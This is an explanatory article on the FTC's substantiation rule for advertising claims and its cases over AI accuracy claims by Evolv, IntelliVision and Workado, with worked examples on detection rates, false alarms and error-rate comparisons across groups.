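# Lesley Fair, the FTC Business Blog and four cases over AI accuracy claims: Evolv, IntelliVision, Workado and accessiBe

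## Lesley Fair, the Business Blog and the rule that proof comes first

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the United States' federal ban on deceptive advertising. Between November 2024 and April 2025, it announced cases against four companies over what they had told customers their artificial intelligence could do. Evolv Technologies sells weapons scanners to schools and stadiums. IntelliVision sells facial recognition software, and accessiBe sells a plug-in for making websites usable by people with disabilities. Workado marketed a tool for telling AI-written text from human writing. All four companies settled, so no court tested the FTC's allegations about their products at trial.

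The rule behind the cases, which is much older than AI, is that a company needs adequate evidence for a factual claim about its product before making it. Advertising lawyers call that evidence substantiation. The FTC has long explained the rule through its Business Blog, where staff lawyers describe new cases in plain English and explain what other companies should learn from them. Lesley Fair, a senior attorney in the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, ran the blog programme for years, as Weingarten (2025) reported in *Longtime FTC attorney leaves agency for DLA Piper*.

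### Fair's departure and the four cases

Fair was known for more than the blog. Mudge, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) recall in *FTC Consumer Protection Updates* that she maintained an outline of FTC precedent for many years and handed it out at the conferences where she gave keynotes. Samuel Levine, then director of the Bureau, thanked her in his speech *A Record of Results for American Consumers* (2024) for "outstanding stewardship of our award-winning business blog" and for her advice to "countless lawyers". Fair now lectures in law at George Washington University.

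Levine gave that speech on 16 September 2024 and announced in it that Fair would leave the FTC that year, after nearly four decades. Our Curious Amalgam's *Who Is Lesley Fair?*, a podcast interview marking her retirement, already introduces her as a former FTC attorney. The episode is undated, but the adjacent episodes are dated 18 and 25 November 2024. The FTC announced the Evolv case on 26 November, IntelliVision on 3 December, accessiBe on 3 January 2025 and Workado on 28 April 2025. Fair is therefore very unlikely to have explained any of the four cases for the agency.

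Staff attorney Julia Solomon Ensor (2024), rather than Fair, covered IntelliVision for the blog on the day of the announcement, in *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies?*. No Business Blog post on Evolv or accessiBe has turned up, and it is unclear whether there was one on Workado. The FTC's press release on Evolv lists Michael Atleson and Katherine Campbell as lead staff attorneys, and for accessiBe the FTC lists Kristin Williams. Two FTC offices published a joint post on the harms of AI, including inflated marketing claims, around the time of the accessiBe announcement, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC finds website overlay tool failed to deliver accessibility promises*.

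### What Fair wrote about AI claims

There is good evidence that Fair wrote at least two posts touching on AI claims, but it is all second-hand because the surviving copies of the FTC's own text show no byline.

The earlier post dates from August 2023, when the FTC sued the company Automators AI. *When the FTC Says "AI" Stands for "Allegedly Inaccurate"*, a post on the law firm blog Advertising Law Updates, credits Fair by name with the joke in its title. The trade website New Cloth Market reprinted the earlier post in full as *Beware of Fraudulent Money Making AI Tools*, crediting only the FTC.

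Most of the post recounts the case. Automators and its predecessor companies offered to run online stores for customers who paid $10,000 to $125,000 up front. The FTC alleged that their sales staff promised monthly profit margins of 8% to 20%, due in part to "AI machine learning". By June 2022, according to the complaint, fewer than one in ten stores were active and making sales. By October, Amazon had suspended or terminated most of them for breaking its policies. The company later sold coaching in how to use ChatGPT to build an Amazon store earning $10,000 a month. Mintz (2023), a law firm's commentary on the case, notes that the FTC alleged most clients never recouped their investment.

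Fair tells the story first, then gives three pointers. Two concern specific laws, one on the sale of business opportunities and one on contracts that stop unhappy customers from speaking out. The other is the general rule, which she calls "FTC 101", that an advertiser must have solid proof before making any objective claim about a product. She adds that cherry-picked results and best-case scenarios do not count as proof.

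The second post, from 9 July 2024, has the same structure. The FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney had just settled with NGL Labs, maker of an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers. Fair (2024), *Anonymous messaging app targeting teens*, is a privacy website's repost of the text. It misspells Fair's first name, but the text matches the FTC's own copy. NGL had told parents that "world class AI content moderation" would filter out bullying. The complaint alleged that the filter often failed, and Fair pointed out that messages such as "You're ugly" should have been easy to anticipate. Under the settlement, NGL had to pay $5 million and was barred from offering anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18.

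In the NGL post, Fair went beyond "FTC 101". She wrote that "AI-related claims aren't puffery" and that the ordinary substantiation rule applies to them. Puffery is boasting so vague that no reasonable customer would treat it as fact, like "the best coffee in town". Taken literally, her sentence is too broad, since "world class" on its own is very vague. But NGL had also told parents that its software removed harmful messages, which is a claim that can be checked.

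In both cases the AI claim was a small part of a much larger alleged deception. Anyone could see, without measuring an error rate, that the stores were closing or that insults were getting through. The four later cases mostly concern products that work to some degree and were sold with claims about how well they work, so the details of the legal test matter more.

### How the FTC judges a claim

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress did not define "deceptive", but the Commission set out a three-part reading in a 1983 policy statement. First, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges this from the standpoint of a customer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the seller is targeting a particular group, such as school security officials, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group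 would understand the message. Third, the misleading point must be material, meaning likely to affect what the customer buys or does. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller intended to deceive.

All of this depends on what the advertisement claims. Express claims are easy to identify because the seller states them outright. Implied claims are what reasonable customers would also understand from the advertisement's wording, pictures and layout as a whole. A seller is responsible for both. If reasonable customers could read an advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to the other.

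A claim can then break the law by being false or by lacking a reasonable basis, which is the FTC's term for adequate substantiation that the seller has before making the claim. The agency often alleges both. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, describes the first count against Evolv as one of "false and unsubstantiated claims". The substantiation requirement matters a great deal for AI products because the FTC can prove a performance claim unsubstantiated by looking at what the company had in its files, while proving it false would require establishing how well the system really works.

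The reasonable basis rule goes back to a 1972 decision about Un-Burn, a sunburn remedy that Pfizer had advertised as anaesthetising the nerves in burnt skin. The Commission decided that making such a claim without a reasonable basis was an unfair practice even if the claim was true, though it dismissed the complaint against Pfizer. The agency later came to treat the practice as deceptive too, because customers assume that a company has some grounds for its factual claims.

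How much evidence is enough depends on what lawyers call the Pfizer factors. A policy statement from 1984 gives the modern list:

- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if the claim is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

There is no formula for combining them, but a company that mentions a particular level of proof, for instance by writing "laboratory tests show", must have at least that much.

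Suppose a company advertises a phone app with the line "Our AI recognises poisonous mushrooms with 99% accuracy", printed over a photograph of a family frying mushrooms they have picked. The accuracy figure is an express claim, and the photograph implies that people can safely rely on the app when deciding which mushrooms to eat. The company needs stronger evidence because the claim is precise, concerns safety and is hard for customers to check. They will use the app minutes before a meal, and a wrong answer could destroy someone's liver. The benefit of a truthful claim is a reason to require less evidence, since a good app could prevent poisonings and an impossible standard of proof would keep it off the market. But the evidence is not very expensive to gather. A mycologist can identify a large set of wild specimens, and staff can photograph them with ordinary phones in ordinary woodland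 light. Experts would surely want the sample to include dangerous lookalikes. A high score on the studio photographs that the developers used to build the app would not be enough.

If the same company sold an app for naming garden birds, a mistake would mean a wrong entry in the user's notebook, so a much smaller test might be enough. The company still could not advertise 99% accuracy without a test that produced about that figure.

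### Atleson and Ensor apply the rule to AI

Michael Atleson, a senior staff attorney in the FTC's Division of Advertising Practices, had begun applying this rule to AI products before the Automators case. He told Weingarten that Fair's humorous style "really gave me the permission structure to write the blog posts on AI" the way he did. In his February 2023 post, "Keep your AI claims in check", he asked advertisers whether they were exaggerating what a product can do, or describing results that hold only for some users or under some conditions. He also asked whether they had adequate proof that the product does a job better than one without AI, whether they knew the foreseeable risks, and whether the product contained any AI at all. Fox Business' *FTC threatens to go after businesses that overhype AI claims* summarised these questions at the time.

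The questions about conditions and comparisons proved the most useful, because Evolv compared its scanners with ordinary metal detectors and the Workado dispute was about which kinds of text its detector had been shown to work on. Atleson ended with a warning about unsupported claims, which Kelley Drye's *FTC Reminds Advertisers to Keep AI Claims in Check* quoted: "You don't need a machine to predict what the FTC might do". In July 2023 he followed with "Watching the detectives", on suspicious marketing for tools that spot AI-generated content, almost two years before the FTC announced a case against a seller of one. By the time of that announcement, Atleson had also moved from writing guidance to litigating, as lead counsel on Evolv.

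An unsigned FTC post on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid describes a related duty for a company that uses AI rather than sells it. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid ran facial recognition in hundreds of stores without asking its first supplier whether anyone had tested the system for accuracy. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, all supposedly matching a single person. The main count was unfairness, because the complaint concerned harm to shoppers rather than advertising. The agency still used familiar language, alleging that Rite Aid had no "reasonable basis to believe that any given match alert was likely to be accurate".

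Ensor took up the subject on 25 September 2024, nine days after Levine announced Fair's departure. The occasion was Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases that the FTC publicised together. Ensor (2024), in *Operation AI Comply*, described each in turn:

| Company | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| DoNotPay | It sold a chatbot as a "robot lawyer" that did not live up to the claim |
| Ascend Ecom | It used deceptive earnings claims to sell "risk free" businesses supposedly run with AI |
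| Ecommerce Empire Builders | It promised quick income from AI-powered online stores |
| FBA Machine | It took more than $15.9 million from customers with promises of passive income |
| Rytr | It sold a writing tool that could produce unlimited fake customer reviews |

Three of the five cases closely resemble Automators, and Rytr concerned what customers could do with the tool rather than how well it worked. DoNotPay most resembles the four later cases because the company made a claim about the quality of its AI's work. It agreed to pay $193,000, and the FTC's proposed order barred it from claiming that its service could replace a professional unless it had evidence. The commissioners approved that case 5-0.

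Ensor advised that "the same old advertising principles apply" and that technical jargon doesn't change the analysis. She warned companies that the FTC's own technologists could examine a product and work out whether it used AI. She asked anyone selling AI as a way to make money for concrete data showing that the promised results were typical for customers.

In the IntelliVision post ten weeks later, Ensor turned to timing. A company that calls its tool accurate and free of bias needs proof "at the time you make the claim", she wrote, and "Testing after the fact isn't enough." If the mushroom company launched in March, ran its first proper test in September and scored 99.2%, its advertisement would have been true all along, but its customers would have spent six months relying on a made-up number that was right only by luck. A rule that accepted late tests would also reward companies for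 advertising first and testing only if the FTC contacted them. The 1984 policy statement does leave the agency some discretion to consider later evidence, for example in deciding whether to bring a case or how broad an order should be. A late test may therefore soften the outcome, though a company could not count on it.

### Where the posts are now

In March 2025, the FTC removed much of this guidance from its website when it took down more than 300 posts under its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson. Engadget's *The FTC has removed all business blog posts from the Biden administration* found no Business Blog posts left from between 21 December 2020 and 7 March 2025, a period that covers every post described here. Common Dreams, citing WIRED, reported that the removed material included guidance on AI.

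Some posts have since come back. Hughes (2025), in *US FTC's guidance reappearing on website, COPPA enforcement emerges as priority*, counted eight on children's privacy by 28 April 2025, along with a few on health data, cars and financial security. A later FTC listing again includes posts from around January 2025, including one signed by Ensor. It is unclear whether all the AI posts have returned. The ACLU of Massachusetts hosts copies of Ensor's two posts, and Fair's survive in the reposts.

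Taking down the posts did not change the law, because they were only staff explanations of Section 5 and the reasonable basis rule. The FTC announced the Workado case the month after the removal. The blog continues but is less personal. In 2026 the FTC signs most entries "BCP Staff", for the Bureau of Consumer Protection. In one of them, staff tell businesses to back up their earnings claims.

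## Matching an accuracy figure to the right test: Workado and IntelliVision

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, told customers that its AI Content Detector could distinguish human writing from AI writing "with 98.3% accuracy". The figure came from a real test, but according to the FTC's *Complaint*, that test used summaries of academic research, while Workado promoted the tool mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday prose.

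Workado offered the detector free from at least November 2022, with limits on length and number of uses. Between September 2023 and August 2024 it also sold unlimited use for $49 a month. Customers pasted in their text, and the tool coloured each sentence red, orange or green according to how likely it was to be AI-generated. Workado promised on its website that this worked on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also warned that search engines and professors might mark down writing that looked like AI. It presented false positives as a strength, saying the detector was "so good" that it would flag human writing "if it sounds robotic".

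### Where the 98.3% came from

Workado's detector used a free model from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Sivesind and Winje, two students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, had made it for a bachelor's thesis on catching machine-written text in academia. In the thesis, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, they explain that they trained their academic detectors on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by researchers and half by ChatGPT.

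The students' summary of results lists the model's accuracy on other abstracts of the same kind as 98.2%, 0.1 percentage points below Workado's figure. The FTC alleges that Workado relied solely on the students' published results for academic text.

Workado's customers were submitting other kinds of text. The website said the detector was "Trained on blog posts, Wikipedia, essays, and more", but the FTC alleges that the students used no blog posts or Wikipedia entries to train this model, and no text from Bard, Claude or GPT-4. It also alleges that Workado never tested the detector under these different conditions. The tasks also differed in a way the FTC does not mention. The students were classifying abstracts, while Workado gave a verdict on every sentence, and a single sentence contains much less evidence of who wrote it.

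There are good reasons to doubt that a score on abstracts would carry over to other kinds of writing. Abstracts are short, formal and mostly follow the same pattern. A model could learn to recognise ChatGPT's imitation of that pattern and still be poor at recognising the advertisements ChatGPT writes for running shoes. The way people use a chatbot also matters. Wikipedia editors often use one for narrow jobs such as summarising, and Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) note in *TSM-Bench* that the results resemble human writing more closely than articles generated from a general request. The same is probably true when a copywriter asks a chatbot to tighten a paragraph.

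Broader training would not have removed the need for a test. Sivesind and Winje trained another version of the model on both abstracts and Wikipedia introductions. They scored it by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged texts that are AI-written. The model scored 99.7% on Wikipedia introductions but only 82.9% on abstracts, even though its training data included 10,000 abstracts.

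Workado could have truthfully advertised its tool as about 98% accurate at telling ChatGPT's research abstracts from real ones, but few copywriters would have paid $49 a month for that.

### What the 53% figure measures

The students had also published results from testing the model on non-academic text, and the FTC's complaint uses two of them. The model's best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI-written text was 74.5%. Its detection rate, the share of AI-written texts it caught, was 53.2%.

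The FTC blurred the two when it announced the case. Its press release gave the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" as just 53%, and Chris Mufarrige, director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), published the same week, correctly applies the figure only to AI-generated text. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* does the same.

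Suppose someone gives the detector 100 AI-written texts and 100 human ones, none of them academic, and assume for now that both figures came from one test with the same even split. With 74.5% accuracy, the detector gets 149 of the 200 right. With a 53.2% detection rate, it catches about 53 of the AI texts. The other 96 or so correct results must be human texts, which leaves about 4 human texts that it wrongly flags.

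A coin toss would flag about 50 of the AI texts, nearly as many as the detector does, but it would also flag about 50 of the human ones, while the detector flags only 4. Of the 57 texts the detector flags, 53 are AI-written, so a flag is usually right. A pass is much less reliable, because about 47 of the 143 texts it passes, or one in three, are AI-written.

The coin comparison does fit a marketer who submits only AI-written copy to see whether it would be detected. Because none of that text is human-written, the detector's accuracy for that customer is its detection rate. In the complaint, the FTC's lawyers drew the comparison for this use, which Workado promoted. Mufarrige applied it to customers checking whether AI wrote a piece of text, and it is too harsh for them.

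The table applies the same error rates to three different piles of 200 texts:

| Texts submitted | AI texts caught | Human texts passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 AI-written | 106 | none submitted | 53% |
| 100 AI-written, 100 human | 53 | 96 | 74.5% |
| 10 AI-written, 190 human | 5 | 182 | 94% |

The bottom row could represent essays from a class in which most students wrote their own. The 94% accuracy seems close to what Workado advertised, but the detector missed half the AI-written essays and flagged 13 students, 8 of them wrongly. The FTC lists wrongly accusing a student among the harms such tools can cause. An accuracy figure means little unless the seller also discloses how many of the test items were AI-written.

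The assumption behind this arithmetic is plausible but unconfirmed. The FTC calls 74.5% the students' "best result", which implies there were others, so the detection rate may come from a different test. Neither figure appears in the students' summary, but the results that do are consistent with tests split evenly between AI and human texts. For example, one of their Wikipedia detectors caught 94.5% of the AI texts with essentially no false alarms, and the average of 94.5% and 100% matches the 97.3% accuracy they report.

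If only a quarter of the non-academic texts had been AI-written, the same two figures would imply about 18 false alarms per 100 human texts instead of 4. False alarms could not exceed 26 per 100 under any mix of human and AI texts, so if both figures come from one test, the detector did better than chance overall.

Because the split was even, the results also show which kinds of errors the model made. On abstracts, it caught 99.7% of the AI texts, and the students' other figures imply a false alarm rate of about 3%. On non-academic text, the false alarm rate barely changed, but the model missed nearly half of the AI texts. It seems to have learned to recognise ChatGPT's abstracts and to classify most other writing as human.

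The confusion over 53% does not affect whether Workado had support for its claim. A customer who believed the advertisement would expect 1.7 mistakes in every 100 texts. At 74.5% accuracy there would be 25.5, or 15 times as many. Workado had not tested its product on marketing copy from all the chatbots it named, and even the 74.5% result could not substitute for that test. The FTC's *Decision and Order* records that Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

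### IntelliVision's claims and the NIST results

IntelliVision, by contrast, had sent its own product for independent testing. The company sold facial recognition software to other manufacturers for use in products such as the 2GIG Edge, a home security system that gives residents access when it recognises their faces. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against IntelliVision, the company submitted its algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. NIST published the results.

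IntelliVision told trade customers it had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. In response, the FTC cited NIST's ranking of algorithms by false non-match rate, which is how often software fails to match two photographs of the same person. For a home security system, a false non-match means a resident can't get in. As of 19 December 2023, IntelliVision had no algorithm in the top 100 on this measure.

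That ranking was for one-to-one matching, in which the software compares a face with a single stored picture. NIST also tests one-to-many matching, in which the software searches a whole database. In those tests, IntelliVision's 2022 algorithm ranked 74th in one category and 95th in another, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. These results are somewhat better but still far from the top. The FTC does not say how many algorithms NIST ranked or how far IntelliVision's error rate was from the leaders', so it is hard to tell how large the exaggeration was.

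Quartz also found a fact sheet on the company's website putting accuracy "as high as +99%". That could be true of an algorithm well outside the top 100. If the leading algorithms fail once in a thousand comparisons, one that fails five times in a thousand is 99.5% accurate but still far behind them.

The claim about training data is easier to check. IntelliVision said it had trained its software on "millions of faces". The FTC alleges that the company used images of about 100,000 people and then generated multiple variants of them. Developers often do this, for instance by changing the lighting or cropping the picture, and it can help software recognise the same person in different conditions, but it doesn't add new people. In another passage, the company wrote of "millions of images", which might be literally true if every variant counts. That defence is much weaker for the claim the FTC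 challenged, which was about "faces".

IntelliVision also said its software "cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". A burglar could try to fool such software by holding up a picture of the homeowner. The company had done some testing, but the FTC alleges it was not enough to support a claim with no exceptions. The tests also did not measure whether the protection worked equally well for different demographic groups.

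The FTC could point to NIST's rankings and to what IntelliVision had used for training, so it alleged that the claims of market-leading accuracy and of training on millions of faces were false. For the claims about spoofing and bias, it alleged only that they were false or unsupported.

### Comparing error rates across groups

The broadest claim was IntelliVision's promise of "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". Even an accurate description of the training data cannot prove that claim. Proving it requires measuring how the finished software performs on each group.

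Facial recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match when the score passes a chosen threshold. To compare groups, a tester keeps the threshold fixed and counts two kinds of error in each group. The software may fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false non-match) or treat two different people as the same person (a false match). At a front door, a false match could let a stranger in. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches, so a tester needs to report both.

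Suppose that at one threshold the software confuses 1 in 10,000 pairs of different men from Poland and 20 in 10,000 pairs of different women from Ghana. It is more than 99.7% accurate on both sets of pairs, but it is 20 times as likely to mistake one of the Ghanaian women for somebody else. A high overall accuracy figure can easily hide a difference of that size.

These numbers are invented, but NIST has found differences in the same direction. Many algorithms it tested produced significantly more false matches for West and East African, East Asian and American Indian faces than for Eastern European ones. False match rates were also higher for women than for men. The FTC alleges that IntelliVision's error rates differed by sex and region of birth too, but it does not say how large the gaps were or which groups fared worse. It also alleges that the company had no testing of its own to support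 the bias claim.

### Ferguson on the word "bias"

All five commissioners voted for the IntelliVision case, but Ferguson wrote separately about the bias charge. He was concerned that people would think the FTC considers software unbiased only if its error rates are equal across race and sex. He said the meaning of "bias" was open to "philosophical and political dispute" and listed some alternatives. Bias might depend on whether the developers meant to discriminate, or on how carefully they tried to avoid artificial disparities in training. It might also depend on whether a disparity reflects a real difference in the world, or a limit on what can be known that would be impossible or too expensive to overcome.

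Ferguson supported the charge anyway, because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it. In his view, the company had to substantiate "all reasonable interpretations" of its claim. A reasonable customer could take "zero gender or racial bias" to mean equal error rates, and IntelliVision's were not equal. Folks (2024) points out in *Face Value* that this is the FTC's long-standing rule on advertisements with more than one meaning, applied to a new subject.

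No single measurement could meet Ferguson's standard. Error rates cannot show what the developers intended, and even the purely statistical readings can conflict. Suppose software controls entry to two apartment buildings, each housing a different ethnic group, and at both it wrongly rejects 2% of residents and wrongly admits 2% of strangers. By the equal-error-rate reading, it has no bias. If residents make 900 attempts to enter the first building and strangers make 100, the software admits 882 residents and 2 strangers. If each group makes 500 attempts at the second, it admits 490 residents and 10 strangers. About 0.2% of admissions are therefore wrong at the first building and 2% at the second. Anyone who thinks an unbiased system should make equally trustworthy decisions about both ethnic groups would call that a failure.

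Software that made no mistakes would pass both statistical tests, but real products make mistakes. The word "zero" is also a problem, because a finite sample can show that a gap is probably small but not that it is zero. Even a company that combined several measurements with records of how it built the software would have trouble supporting the claim as IntelliVision wrote it.

Ferguson suggests that a company can meet this standard by defining "bias" in its claim. IntelliVision could have published its false match and false non-match rates for each group and claimed only that the gaps were below a stated size. The FTC would then judge the claim against those numbers. The rule also covers only reasonable readings of a claim, so a company does not have to satisfy every possible definition of bias.

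Ferguson cites no survey showing that customers understood the phrase as he suggests, but his reading is fair, especially for IntelliVision's audience. The company sold to manufacturers and large integrators, who could well have known that NIST compares error rates across groups. IntelliVision would have struggled to defend the claim under any statistical definition if, as the FTC alleges, it had no testing to support it.

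### EPIC's request for independent tests

The FTC invited public comments on the proposed Workado settlement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) supported the settlement but asked for two changes. The first would require Workado to get independent tests of its products before making any marketing claims about them. EPIC argued that ordinary customers cannot test an AI product themselves and that companies cannot be trusted to check their own.

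One of EPIC's examples was a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis, sold by the unrelated company Epic as 76% to 83% accurate. A later study of 27,000 patients found that the figure was closer to 63% and that the algorithm had missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. A buyer could not have worked out that miss rate from the accuracy figure. But in a summary of its comment, EPIC repeated the mistake in the FTC's press release and called Workado's detector "only 53% accurate".

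Independent testing alone would not have solved the problem in either case. The Norwegian students had no stake in Workado's sales, and they published their weak results along with their strong ones. IntelliVision's results came from a government laboratory. A rule requiring independent tests would have helped Workado's customers only if it also required testing on the kinds of text those customers submitted.

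EPIC also asked the FTC to call Workado's conduct unfair as well as deceptive. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes customers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. EPIC argued that customers had paid for a service that could not perform as promised, and that the deception had kept them from avoiding the loss. The FTC's complaint ends with the stock phrase "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", but its only count alleges a false or unsubstantiated claim.

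The FTC voted 3-0 to approve the final order and respond to the two comments. The terms listed in its announcement do not include outside testing, and the complaint it issued with the order in August 2025 still has no separate unfairness count.

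## Supporting a promise about every weapon or any website: Evolv and accessiBe

Workado could have kept its 98.3% accuracy claim by saying which texts it applied to. Evolv and accessiBe would have found it harder to keep their claims, because the FTC accused them of promising results without exceptions. According to the FTC, Evolv promised that its scanner would detect all weapons, and accessiBe promised that its plug-in would make any website meet the international accessibility standard. One failure is enough to disprove such a promise, but finding out how well the product works takes much more evidence.

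### How the Express scanner works

An ordinary walk-through metal detector creates a changing magnetic field, which causes small electric currents in any metal that passes through. The National Academies explain that when those currents exceed a preset level, an operator looks for a weapon.

Evolv's Express relies on much the same physics but extracts more information from the signal. According to Evolv, the scanner's low-frequency radio waves magnetise metal objects or create currents in them, and the software describes each response with a "magnetic polarizability tensor", a three-by-three grid of numbers for how strongly an object responds to a field from different directions. A gun barrel, for example, responds differently along its length than across it, whereas a steel ball responds equally from every side. From the grid, the software estimates the object's volume, shape and electrical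 properties. It then uses a classifier, trained on weapons and everyday things such as keys, belts and laptops, to determine whether to raise the alarm.

In a complaint quoted by EFF, a digital rights group, the FTC says that calling Express a weapons detector is "solely a marketing distinction" because it detects only metal and harmless metal can set it off. EFF goes too far in concluding from this that Express is fundamentally no different from a metal detector, since a machine that estimates shape could ignore a phone that a simpler one would flag. But a ceramic knife would get past either machine, so no amount of AI training could make a promise to detect all weapons literally true.

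### What a missed knife proves

The FTC alleged that Evolv had misrepresented Express as able to:

- detect all weapons
- ignore harmless personal items, even in pockets and bags
- find weapons faster and more accurately than metal detectors, with fewer false alarms
- cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors

Evolv made some of these claims explicitly, saying on its website that its AI was "alarming only on those that actually present a threat". It implied others. Don Maye of IPVM, a research group that covers the security industry, recalls Evolv promising "weapon free zones", and a school that pays for one would reasonably expect no weapons to get in.

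In October 2022, a student reportedly carried a seven-inch knife through an Express scanner at a school in New York State and stabbed another student with it. Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors* gives two more examples from the complaint: a scanner missed an off-duty police officer's gun and sounded an alarm for a student's lunchbox.

If those reports are right, the claims about all weapons and harmless items were false. But the knife was discovered only because someone used it, and nobody knows how many other weapons students carried in unnoticed, so the reports do not give a detection rate.

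Evolv's successes also don't show what share of weapons it catches. The company says Express has "detected and stopped" more than 355,000 weapons since 2022, according to Truth in Advertising, a group that monitors marketing claims. That number would be the same whether Express missed another 3,500 weapons in that time, and so caught 99% of them, or missed another 355,000 and caught half.

To measure a detection rate, testers have to carry known weapons through the scanner and count the alarms. Even a perfect score would not prove that the scanner detects every weapon. A scanner that misses 1 knife in 100 still has about a 5% chance of detecting 300 in a row, so detecting all 300 would show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 passes without a miss. Either result would apply only to the kinds of knives, hiding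 places and scanner setting in the test.

### Missed weapons and false alarms

After the stabbing, school officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%. The FTC's summary doesn't specify what the 50% is a share of, but it is almost certainly people or scans rather than alarms, because a scanner would be performing remarkably well if only half its alarms were false.

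In *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman report records from schools in Dorchester County, Maryland. Over seven months, Express raised 33,515 alarms in 145,460 scans, and staff verified 123 weapons. The scanner flagged 23% of scans, and about one alarm in 272 was for a weapon. Guards who find nothing in the other 271 searches are likely to search less carefully. In Pittsburgh, Express flagged a student's gun but the school failed to confiscate it. The article does not explain why.

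Changing the sensitivity involves the same kind of trade-off as changing the matching threshold in facial recognition, because a small knife and the metal in a ring binder can produce similar signals. Better software can tell them apart more often, which is the main appeal of using AI here. Where the signals still overlap, the operator has to choose between missing knives and searching people with binders. The FTC alleged that Evolv had implied its customers could avoid that choice.

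In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives. The FTC's press release says this was "to reduce false positive rates", which is backwards. The release also reports Evolv's warning that the setting would cause more false alarms, might require more staff and would still miss some knives. Evolv also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand, which leaves a school doing much of what it would do with an ordinary metal detector.

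The company has since made the trade-off part of its sales pitch. In a brochure for a combined system, Evolv (2026) says that sending bags through a separate AI-powered X-ray machine can reduce alarms from Express. Customers can then set Express to a higher sensitivity to look for smaller weapons on people's bodies.

### Comparing Express with a metal detector

The trade-off makes comparisons easy to rig, even by accident. The figures in this table are made up:

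| Machine and setting | Knives caught, out of 100 | Harmless visitors stopped, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI scanner, low sensitivity | 60 | 50 |
| AI scanner, high sensitivity | 90 | 500 |
| Metal detector, belongings in trays | 90 | 200 |

The seller of this scanner could say that it catches as many knives as a metal detector and that it stops only a quarter as many harmless visitors. Each claim is true at one setting, but no single setting achieves both. In a fair test, the same people would walk through both machines with the same weapons and belongings. Testers would adjust the machines until both caught the same share of weapons, then compare false alarms, speed and staffing.

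Real-world figures from different places cannot replace that test, because they don't show how a metal detector would have done in the same place. During a trial in the New York subway, Express produced 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, or about 4%, according to EFF. It also found 12 knives and no guns. IPVM reported false alarm rates as high as 60% at some schools, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). The rates may differ because students carry more laptops and binders than most subway passengers, or because the operators chose different settings.

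Labour costs depend on the setting too. Morandi, writing as an Evolv executive in *Evolv Express® vs. the Traditional Walk-Through Metal Detector*, claimed that a venue screening 800 people an hour would need 60% fewer guards. At the low setting in the table, guards would have to search 50 of every 1,000 harmless visitors. If each search takes 30 seconds, those searches would take 25 minutes, compared with more than four hours at the high setting. A customer who saves 70% on labour at the low setting could lose all of that saving at the high one. EFF also puts a typical Evolv contract at five times the cost of traditional metal detectors.

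### The stadium test

Evolv could cite a field test of Express, which the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, based at the University of Southern Mississippi, ran at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in 2021. The following year Evolv released a fairly favourable 25-page report but withheld a 52-page version. IPVM obtained the longer version after someone released it by mistake in response to a public records request.

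NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* reports that in the tests, Express caught most guns but missed very small handguns on two passes, and it caught only 58% of knives. Truth in Advertising quotes the testers' conclusion that the system was "incapable of detecting every knife" at the sensitivity they observed. The testers recommended "full-transparency to potential customers".

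This is much stronger evidence than the stabbing. It gives a detection rate, though only for one set of weapons at one setting, and it comes from a test Evolv itself relied on. The result contradicted any claim to detect all weapons.

The FTC's second count concerned how Evolv described the test. Evolv had called the Center "a trusted, fully independent third party". As Ferguson summarises the complaint, it failed to disclose that it had helped design the experiment, worked with the Center to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored lunches at the Center's conferences. EPIC's proposal for independent testing would need to rule out such arrangements, because a tester is not meaningfully independent if it lets the seller edit the report.

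Evolv could have made a narrower claim. In a demonstration video, an executive who was asked about knives said that Express was designed to find "weapons that can cause mass casualty events". That claim would have been easier to support than "all weapons", although the company would still have had to account for the small handguns.

### Evolv's reply and its customers

Evolv (2024) disagreed with the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It said the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology" and that the inquiry was about "past marketing language".

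The reply is partly fair, because the case was about advertising and the FTC did not claim that Express was useless. But the marketing was about performance, and the complaint alleges that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings. Reliable detection seems to be part of a weapons scanner's "fundamental effectiveness". The FTC's decision not to bring a broader charge also doesn't show that the scanner works well.

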